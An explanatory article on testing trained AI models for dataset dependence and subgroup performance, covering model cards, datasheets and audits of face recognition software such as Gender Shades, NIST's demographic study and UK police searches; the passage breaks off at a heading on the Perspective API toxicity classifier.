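# Empirical test suites for trained AI models: dependence on training data and performance across subgroups

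## What testing a trained model means, and what model cards and datasheets record

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a learning procedure adjusts these until the program's outputs match the answers in a large collection of examples. Spam filters, speech recognisers, software that reads X-rays and large language models are all made this way. Engineers can check conventional software by reading it line by line against a specification, but this is of little use with a trained model, because the code describes only the learning procedure and the parameters, often millions of them or more, have no meaning individually. Testers have to run the model on cases with known answers to find out what it will do and for whom it will fail.

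A test suite is a fixed set of such runs, with stated data, measures and acceptance criteria (the results a model must reach to pass, set before testing). Developers repeat it whenever the model changes. Trained models also need separate tests for two questions that hardly arise for ordinary software. The first is dataset dependence, which is how far the model's behaviour, or its measured score, would change if the training data had been different. The second is whether the model works equally well for each subgroup, meaning each part of the tested population that shares an attribute such as sex, age, dialect or type of camera. Outsiders can look for answers in datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe models and report their test results. Researchers proposed both kinds of document in 2018.

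### Held-out tests and distribution shift

Developers normally split their examples at random into a training set, which the model learns from, and a held-out test set, which they use after training to measure performance. Random splitting makes the two sets similar, except that the model has been trained on only one of them. The split exposes a model that has memorised its training examples without learning anything more general, because such a model will score well on the training set and badly on the test set.

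D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good held-out score as a kind of guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future examples from P, the distribution behind the training data. P describes the process that produced the examples, including how often it produces each kind. The guarantee doesn't cover data from other distributions. Because it concerns an average, it also doesn't cover performance on any particular group within P.

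Models in use normally receive data from sources other than those they were trained on. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank starts lending in another region, for example, the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Any such difference is called distribution shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes, a change in the population and a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. Both can produce the same visible change in the data. Because true answers often arrive late or not at all, operators commonly monitor only the inputs, but an alarm about the inputs does not show whether the model's performance has worsened. The paper's method therefore recreates the observed shift on older data with known answers and measures the model's performance there. In experiments on real datasets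 with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

A more direct check is external validation, which means testing on data from a place, period or source that contributed nothing to training. Researchers do not routinely do this. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 26 gave error bars or another indication of variation, and results by subgroup were rare. In defence of same-source testing, the paper explains that researchers mostly want to know whether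 one learning method beats another, and a shared test of this kind is a reasonable way to find out. A hospital or a bank, however, wants to know how one particular model will behave in one particular setting. The researchers' test was not designed to show this, and a developer who uses it for that purpose is assuming that the setting resembles the source of the training data.

### Error rates, AUC and averages

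For a model that answers yes or no, each test case is a true positive (TP), a true negative (TN), a false positive (FP) or a false negative (FN). The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of actual negatives (cases whose right answer is no) that the model wrongly flags. The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of actual positives (cases whose right answer is yes) that it misses. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 80 of the 100 people with the disease and 90 of the 900 healthy people. Its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate is 10%. Its accuracy, the share of right answers, is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program flagging nobody would score. Of the 170 people it flags, 90 are healthy, so its false discovery rate is 53%.

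Many models produce a score, and a person or another program then picks a threshold above which to act. AUC (area under the curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, if three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negative cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

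AUC has a weakness for anyone about to use a model, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a second subgroup's seven scores were all 0.1 lower, its AUC would still be 0.83. But with a common threshold of 0.55, the model would miss two in three positive cases in that subgroup, compared with one in three in the original group. Hutchinson and colleagues raise this objection in general terms and recommend that developers report error measures at a range of actual thresholds for real applications.

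An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups because it is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 test cases come from a group with a 3% error rate and 500 from a group with a 20% error rate. The model makes 285 errors in the large group and 100 in the small one, so the overall rate is 3.85%, although the small group's rate is nearly seven times the large group's. The overall rate can even improve while the small group's gets worse. If a new version lowers the large group's rate to 2% but raises the small group's to 35%, the total falls to 365 errors, or 3.65%, and a developer who looks only at that figure would see only an improvement. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a clinic where half the patients come from the small group, the original model would have an error rate of 11.5%,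 even with the same error rate for each group.

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance for each subgroup as well as for the whole test set, can reveal differences that an overall score hides, but only between the groups that somebody thought to separate. For example, a model might be tested on 1,000 cases split evenly among younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Suppose it errs on 2% of younger women and older men, and on 18% of older women and younger men. The error rate is then 10% for women, men, the young and the old, so a table by sex and a table by age would show no differences. The problem appears only for intersectional subgroups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once. If the test data carry no label for the attribute that matters, the affected people form a hidden subgroup, and splitting the results by the available labels may not find them.

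### Four senses of dataset dependence

People who call a model "dependent on its data" may mean any of four things, and an experiment can settle one without settling the others.

Retrained models can have similar held-out scores but behave differently in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and code, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The resulting models had practically equal held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that a held-out score does not determine. Stratified tests compared performance across groups within an ordinary test set. Shifted tests used data from a distribution deliberately different from the training distribution, P. Contrastive tests altered an input in a controlled way to check whether the output changed when it should not. Models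 with practically equal held-out scores performed differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training pipeline underspecified, because many different models fit the data and achieve the same held-out score, and arbitrary details of training determine which one it produces. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model tested, and developers cannot assume it holds for a retrained version just because the held-out scores are equal.

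Another is reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but have no valid connection with it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The held-out pictures had the same layout, so all three rules would pass any test drawn from the same source. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

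A model may learn a shortcut because it predicts better than the intended rule or because it predicts equally well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks can reflect a doctor's judgement that nothing else in the picture reveals, so a model must use them to get the best possible held-out score, and every retrained model should have the same defect. In other cases, the picture contains enough information for the intended rule to do as well as the shortcut. Retrained models may then differ in which shortcut they use, or in whether they use one at all. Comparing several training runs on the same stress test therefore gives some indication of whether the problem comes from the data or from several rules fitting the data equally well.

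Data attribution estimates how much one training example, or one batch from one source, contributed to a given output. The cleanest definition of that contribution is the difference in output between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Measuring this for each of a million examples would take a million retrainings, so researchers usually estimate the difference. Training is also noisy, so if two runs on identical data differ by some amount, a difference of that size after removing an example is not evidence that the example mattered.

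Finally, the training data may contain test questions or their answers. This is called contamination, and it affects the measured score more than the model itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test questions also occur in the training data, and that the model answers all of those and 60% of the rest correctly. It scores 64%, but its accuracy on new questions is 60%. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. A random split can put one photograph of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, so the same patient appears in both.

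### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, in seven groups that roughly follow the dataset's lifecycle.

The questions on motivation cover why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it. The composition group is the longest. It covers what the instances represent, how many there are, whether they are a sample and of what, what is missing, which errors or redundancies the data contain, and how the creators recommend splitting the data into training and test sets. For data about people, the creators also state which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how large each one is. The questions on collection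 cover the instruments, the time frame, the sampling strategy, the workers' pay and the consent of the people in the data. Another group covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, including whether the raw data were kept. The remaining groups cover uses (including ones to avoid), distribution and maintenance.

A tester needs several of these answers. The time frame and sampling strategy determine which other data would count as external. Redundancies and recommended splits are relevant to contamination. The answer about subpopulations determines whether a tester can break results down by subgroup. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impossible because dataset creators lack demographic labels, for reasons that include privacy.

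The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" are not intended as a checklist or as a complete or prescriptive set, and the paper states that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains. It notes that in electronics, datasheets complement International Electrotechnical Commission standards, which specify operating characteristics and tests for components. Machine learning had no equivalent standards when it adopted datasheets.

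A later proposal, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to testing. It models dataset development on software engineering and calls for five documents, including a requirements specification, which states the properties the data should have, and a testing report, which records whether the finished dataset meets those requirements and is safe to use. The people responsible for the testing report include an adversarial tester. A datasheet does not set requirements in advance and then record whether the dataset meets them.

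### The model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that each released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections, to complement the datasheet.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Primary uses and users; uses out of scope |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments across which performance may vary; which of these the tests cover, and why |
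| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
| Training data | The same detail as for evaluation data where possible; otherwise at least the distribution over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life and health, steps taken to reduce harm |
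| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, the ideal test dataset |

A model card covers testing mainly in its sections on factors, metrics and quantitative analyses. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report results for each factor separately (unitary results) and for combinations of factors (intersectional results). They also ask for confidence intervals where possible, because error estimates become less certain as groups shrink. They use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to show why single factors are not enough. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

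"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends listing all four error rates that can be calculated from a table of the model's right and wrong answers, and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. The choice matters because the operator of a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. The paper also suggests using more than one test set. For a model meant for a fairly uniform workplace, one set would match the staff, and another would contain people likely to be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

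Their worked example shows both what a card can bring out and how much it can leave open. It describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, with error rates by sex and age and 95% confidence intervals. For older men the false discovery rate was much higher than for other groups, so many of the older men whom the model labelled as smiling were not. Men overall had the higher false negative rate. But the training data and the test data are two parts of the same public collection, so the whole card rests on a same-source test. The collection has no labels for skin type, and the card therefore has no results by skin type; the caveats section says as much. (A second example, for a model that scores the toxicity of comments, uses synthetic test sentences.)

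Mitchell and colleagues ask for less detail about training data than about test data. They accept that training data may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, and in that case ask only for basic facts about the distribution over groups. This is a serious limitation for assessing dataset dependence, because a reader who does not know where the training data came from cannot judge whether a test set is external or overlaps with the training data.

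Model cards also have no enforcement mechanism. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's usefulness and accuracy rely "on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and calls it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. It lists outside audits and adversarial testing as tools to use alongside cards, and notes that machine learning has no standard stress tests. Model cards do not supply any. Their prompts cover which measures the developers chose and why, but leave both the tests and the pass marks to the developers. The same is true of datasheets.

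### The formats in use

Model cards are widely used, but developers complete some sections far more often than others. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, in October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of them, the limitations section in 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. The results that cards did give were usually aggregate figures for a whole test set, which can hide a group with a 20% error rate.

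Newer surveys find more text but much the same weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the same site in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them. The safety sections often consisted of broad disclaimers, with no test protocol and no account of observed failures. Downloads had practically no statistical relation to how much governance documentation a model had. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in model documentation, including 97 for usage information alone. About 60% of the 100 Hugging Face cards in its sample touched on bias and fairness, often superficially. Counts of headings and keywords are a crude measure, and a short section can contain a good test. Still, readers can seldom use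 cards like these to compare two models' false negative rates for the same subgroup.

The largest developers also tend to disclose little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, and companies again tended to do poorly on the indicators about data.

Efforts to tighten the formats differ in how much detail they ask for. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) rates the coverage of fairness in model cards as "encouraged but general" and proposes a separate fairness card to document the evaluation itself, including which families of prompts the testers used, how results varied between random seeds, and how often the model refused to answer. The American standards agency NIST has chosen a more flexible approach in its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates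 for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which contains one template for datasets and another for models. NIST intends to submit both to the international standards process. The basic templates require only a field identifying the dataset or model. They recommend describing a dataset's composition and provenance, and make information about a model's training and evaluation optional. An annex offers a more detailed default profile, but organisations may modify or replace it. A model's documentation could therefore conform to the basic template without containing any test results.

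### Claims, evidence and argument

Safety engineers call the step from test results to a justified decision "assurance". An assurance case sets out its three parts, a claim, evidence and an argument, in a structured form. The claim might be that, in hospitals with a certain type of scanner, a model misses no more than 5% of fractures in any age band. The evidence might be false negative rates by age band from two such hospitals. The argument consists of the reasons that evidence supports the claim: the two hospitals resemble the others, the labels are right, and the version under test is the version in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. It also distinguishes evidence about a model's behaviour under test from evidence that explains its internal workings.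 The fracture claim is constrained, and its evidence is behavioural. A model card has room for the evidence, and its intended-use section can hold the constraints. It has no section for the argument, though the prompt about why the developers chose a particular test set comes close.

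## Face analysis software tested by skin type, sex and region

In 2017 the standard collections of face photographs had no labels for skin type, so testers could not use them to compare error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled two of these collections by hand. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first collection and darker-skinned women 4.4%. In the second, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%.

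### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because women held a large share of the seats and the two groups' populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits were public and should have been easy to analyse, since the sitters faced the camera in steady light with neutral or smiling expressions. Software that failed on these photographs would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

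Buolamwini, Gebru and a third annotator labelled each portrait for sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. They merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", since a label based on a photograph can easily be one step off. They based the sex labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only two values because the products under test did the same. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the finished set.

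In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies disclosed its training data or published results on existing tests of this task.

| Error rate | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
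| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The error rates reported by Buolamwini and Gebru seem to be the share of portraits misclassified in each group, although they define the error rate in the same way as a false discovery rate. Weighting the Microsoft and IBM figures by group size reproduces the overall rates, and Buolamwini and Gebru also treat the figures as shares of misclassified portraits in their discussion.

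Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones, but the higher rate did not extend to darker-skinned men, the group it classified best. Nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women.

Image quality was a possible alternative explanation, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set, but none of the men or lighter-skinned women. The set contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as roughly 10%, but the gap is still too large for image quality to explain all of it. Buolamwini and Gebru do not conclude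 that skin colour itself caused the errors. It may be correlated with facial proportions or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which they could not check.

### The re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They report that all three companies named in the first audit released updates within seven months of it, and that their products' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, compared with overall rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

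Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, serve as a rough control group. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, their products should have improved too, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were within the range of the named companies' original rates. However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos at the time of the first audit, so they may have improved a good deal from even higher error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not pick the first three companies at random. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments and market share, and such companies may be quicker to fix any fault. Since Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, the comparison is about the effect of being named, beyond the effect of the information itself.

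Another weakness is the reuse of the test set. Buolamwini and Gebru had made the portraits available for download, so a company could have improved its results on those 1,270 faces, or on official portraits generally, more than on other images. Results on a second test set that no company had seen would have better shown how far the improvement extended. Publicity was a likely cause of the updates, given the size and timing of the change. Model cards were partly a response to audits of this kind.

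### Labelling a face and matching two faces

Software that classifies sex assigns one of two labels to a single photograph, while software that recognises people estimates whether different photographs show the same person. A neural network first turns each face into a list of numbers called a template, and a second program computes a similarity score for two templates. The system reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Slides by Grother, a scientist at NIST, note that the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy. Scores from different companies' software have no common scale. In Grother's example, two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart scored 6803.72 with one company's software and 0.4118 with another's, and both were strong matches.

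A product may get a woman's sex wrong and still match her photographs correctly, because the features that distinguish her from other women need not be the ones that distinguish women from men. A sex classifier's error rate therefore does not estimate the risk that a police search will pick out the wrong person. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification and verification to future work, and NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions from studies like theirs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*.

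The match threshold can also cause unequal errors. Owners normally set one threshold for everybody, but the software may give pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation higher in group B than in group A. If the threshold is four standard deviations above group A's average, about 3 in 100,000 pairs in group A produce a false match. The same threshold is only three standard deviations above group B's average, so about 135 in 100,000 pairs there produce one, 43 times as many. If the owner lowers the threshold by two standard deviations, the rates rise to 2.3% and 15.9%, but the ratio falls to seven. A stricter threshold thus reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates.

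### NIST's demographic study

NIST published a study of face recognition software in December 2019. According to CPO Magazine, it used several collections of mostly high-quality photographs and included border-crossing photographs as an example of poor quality. The study covered one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and one-to-many searches, which compare one photograph with a whole database. For the searches, NIST used 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database.

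NIST's main finding was that false positive rates varied far more between groups, often by factors of 10 to more than 100, than false negative rates, which often varied by factors below 3. In the higher-quality photographs, which came from applications, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), a summary of the results, reports that African American women had higher false positive rates in one-to-many searches, though not with every algorithm, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

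False positives, which showed the larger differences between groups, are the more serious error in mugshot searches because they can put an innocent person under suspicion.

The industry and government users responded by pointing to the best products. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences between groups, and that important US government programmes used them. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reports that US Customs and Border Protection defended its use of the technology and described its steps to make identification reliable. This response is consistent with NIST's results, but a result for the best algorithms is useful only to a buyer who has one of them in the version NIST tested.

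NIST has since turned the study into an ongoing series. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, of draft summary measures that indicate how each one-to-one algorithm's false negatives and false positives vary by age, sex and race. Buyers can look up a particular product, but the table does not cover one-to-many searches, the kind police run.

### Region of development and unseen training data

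Many of the algorithms in the 2019 study came from China, and CPO Magazine reports that these tended to be more accurate on East Asian faces. Some did not produce the excess false positives on those faces that were common in other software. O'Toole's *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, which combined eight algorithms from Western countries and, separately, five from East Asia. At the low rates of false matches that security uses require, the Western combination recognised Caucasian faces more accurately than East Asian ones, while the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces.

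The difference in these results must come at least partly from how the developers made their products. If East Asian faces were harder for any software to tell apart, or if the photographs of them were worse, software from both regions should have had the same difficulty. Training data is the obvious candidate, since a developer in China probably has easier access to photographs of Chinese faces.

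Still, the testers had the finished software and not its training data. Country of development is only a proxy for the mix of faces a company used, since a company in China could have trained largely on photographs of Western celebrities. Region may also correlate with other choices, such as which faces developers use to compare versions before release. Better methods might also shrink the gaps without any change in the mix of faces, since the most accurate algorithms in NIST's searches were also among the most equitable. The test results support claims about a product, such as that its false positive rate is low for East Asian faces. Showing that the training data made the difference would require training the same algorithm on different mixes of faces and testing the results on the same photographs.

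Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether the regional pattern also held for sex classification. Their portraits came only from African and European parliaments, so the test could not show whether Face++ did better on East Asian faces.

### British police searches

Police forces across the UK use software from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, and the software returns similar faces from about 19 million custody images. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the software's first published test by subgroup.

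The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, carried out that test with photographs it had first used to evaluate another company's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The cohort was 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,513 searches in which the person had a photograph in the reference database and 3,914 in which the person did not. The database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White).

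With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so groups practically did not differ. Differences appeared when NPL applied a threshold and ran searches for people not in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one false match and, in the second column, the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person.

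| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
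| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between Black and White women follows the same pattern as in the bell-curve example. The false match rate for Black women is about five times the rate for White women at 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and 99 times at 0.80, while the difference between the rates shrinks from 57 percentage points to 35 and then to 10. Someone who judged the software by the ratio alone would prefer the 0.70 setting, at which seven in ten searches for Black women return a false match.

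The ratio of 99 is also imprecise, because the 0.1% rate for White women represents only one search out of about 800 (82 volunteers with about ten searches each). The 9.9% rate for Black women is much better established, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

At 0.90 the software made no false matches, and the groups differed instead in how often it missed people it should have found. It missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of White volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. NPL found the differences between all three groups statistically significant.

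A false match in this kind of search mainly affects the person in the database who looks similar, not the person in the submitted photograph. NPL therefore also estimated who would appear as false top matches if the searches followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in the figures it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they made up 9% of the false top matches. For Asian men the shares were about 7% and 27%. The balanced test database affects these figures, because the real one contains a different mix of people. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the bias of the algorithm.

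### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

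Nobody outside the police can tell from these figures how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 reduced the rate of correct identifications by only 2.4 percentage points, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were false. But NPL's photographs were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred CCTV image of the right person may score much lower, and a higher threshold would then remove many true matches too. A test with photographs like those police submit could have shown how many true matches were lost.

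Database size also complicates the choice. If each comparison has the same small chance *p* of producing a false match, independently of the others, a search of *N* images returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. On that assumption, a false match rate of 0.2% with 180,000 images would rise to roughly 19% with 19 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because false matches cluster on certain faces, but the low rates in the table do not carry over directly to the national database.

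The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least about a tenth of searches for Black women returned a false match. The Home Office describes this as a higher chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

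When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm, that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It said that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that officers treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition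 bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the tested version dated from 2020 and Cognitec had updated the product several times since. The results may therefore not apply to Cognitec's current software, but police were using the old version to search people's photographs.

The inspectors' findings of November 2026 weaken the Home Office's case for relying on human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of them. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted on one without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many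 people officers had questioned after a false match.

### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same photographs through the replacement algorithm, made by Idemia. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a false match was 3051. Any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

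The software may still make errors elsewhere despite its perfect results on this test. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The cohort included 60 Black women. Several photographs of one woman are far from independent, so a cautious tester would count only 60 trials, which allows a false match rate of up to about 5% for this group. Poorer photographs would also lower the scores of true matches, and a larger database would raise the highest score of a false match, so the gap between the two may close in practice.

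NPL also tried thresholds outside the gap, and the differences reappeared. When it set the threshold so that 5% of searches returned a false match overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. With a strict threshold that found 95% of true matches overall, the rate was 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men. The new algorithm is still clearly better than Cognitec's software. At a setting with 2.0% false matches overall, its rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at a setting with 2.7% overall.

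A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". NPL's narrower finding was that its test showed no such bias at some thresholds. In its more carefully worded *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the settings on NPL's results and other evidence and to monitor the system in use.

NPL's acceptance criteria are easier to meet than they may appear. NPL counts a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no consequence for the people concerned. The rates of 9.1% and 3.2% pass under the second criterion because the differences between the six groups of sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant at that setting. With fewer volunteers, even larger differences would have passed. If the criterion instead required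 evidence that no group's rate exceeds a stated limit, it would be harder to meet with a smaller test.

Later tests covered live recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) evaluated one such product, Corsight's Apollo 4, in March 2026. The same month, the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. In November the government promised new laws, with an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

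## Text models tested by identity term and dialect

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, could measure the errors of its own text model and also retrain it on a different mix of data to find their cause. Outside testers of face recognition software could only measure its errors, because they had no way to retrain it. Since 2017 Jigsaw has run Perspective API, a free service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers including the New York Times built the service into their comment systems. Its classifier is the second worked example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting".

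### How "gay" came to predict toxicity

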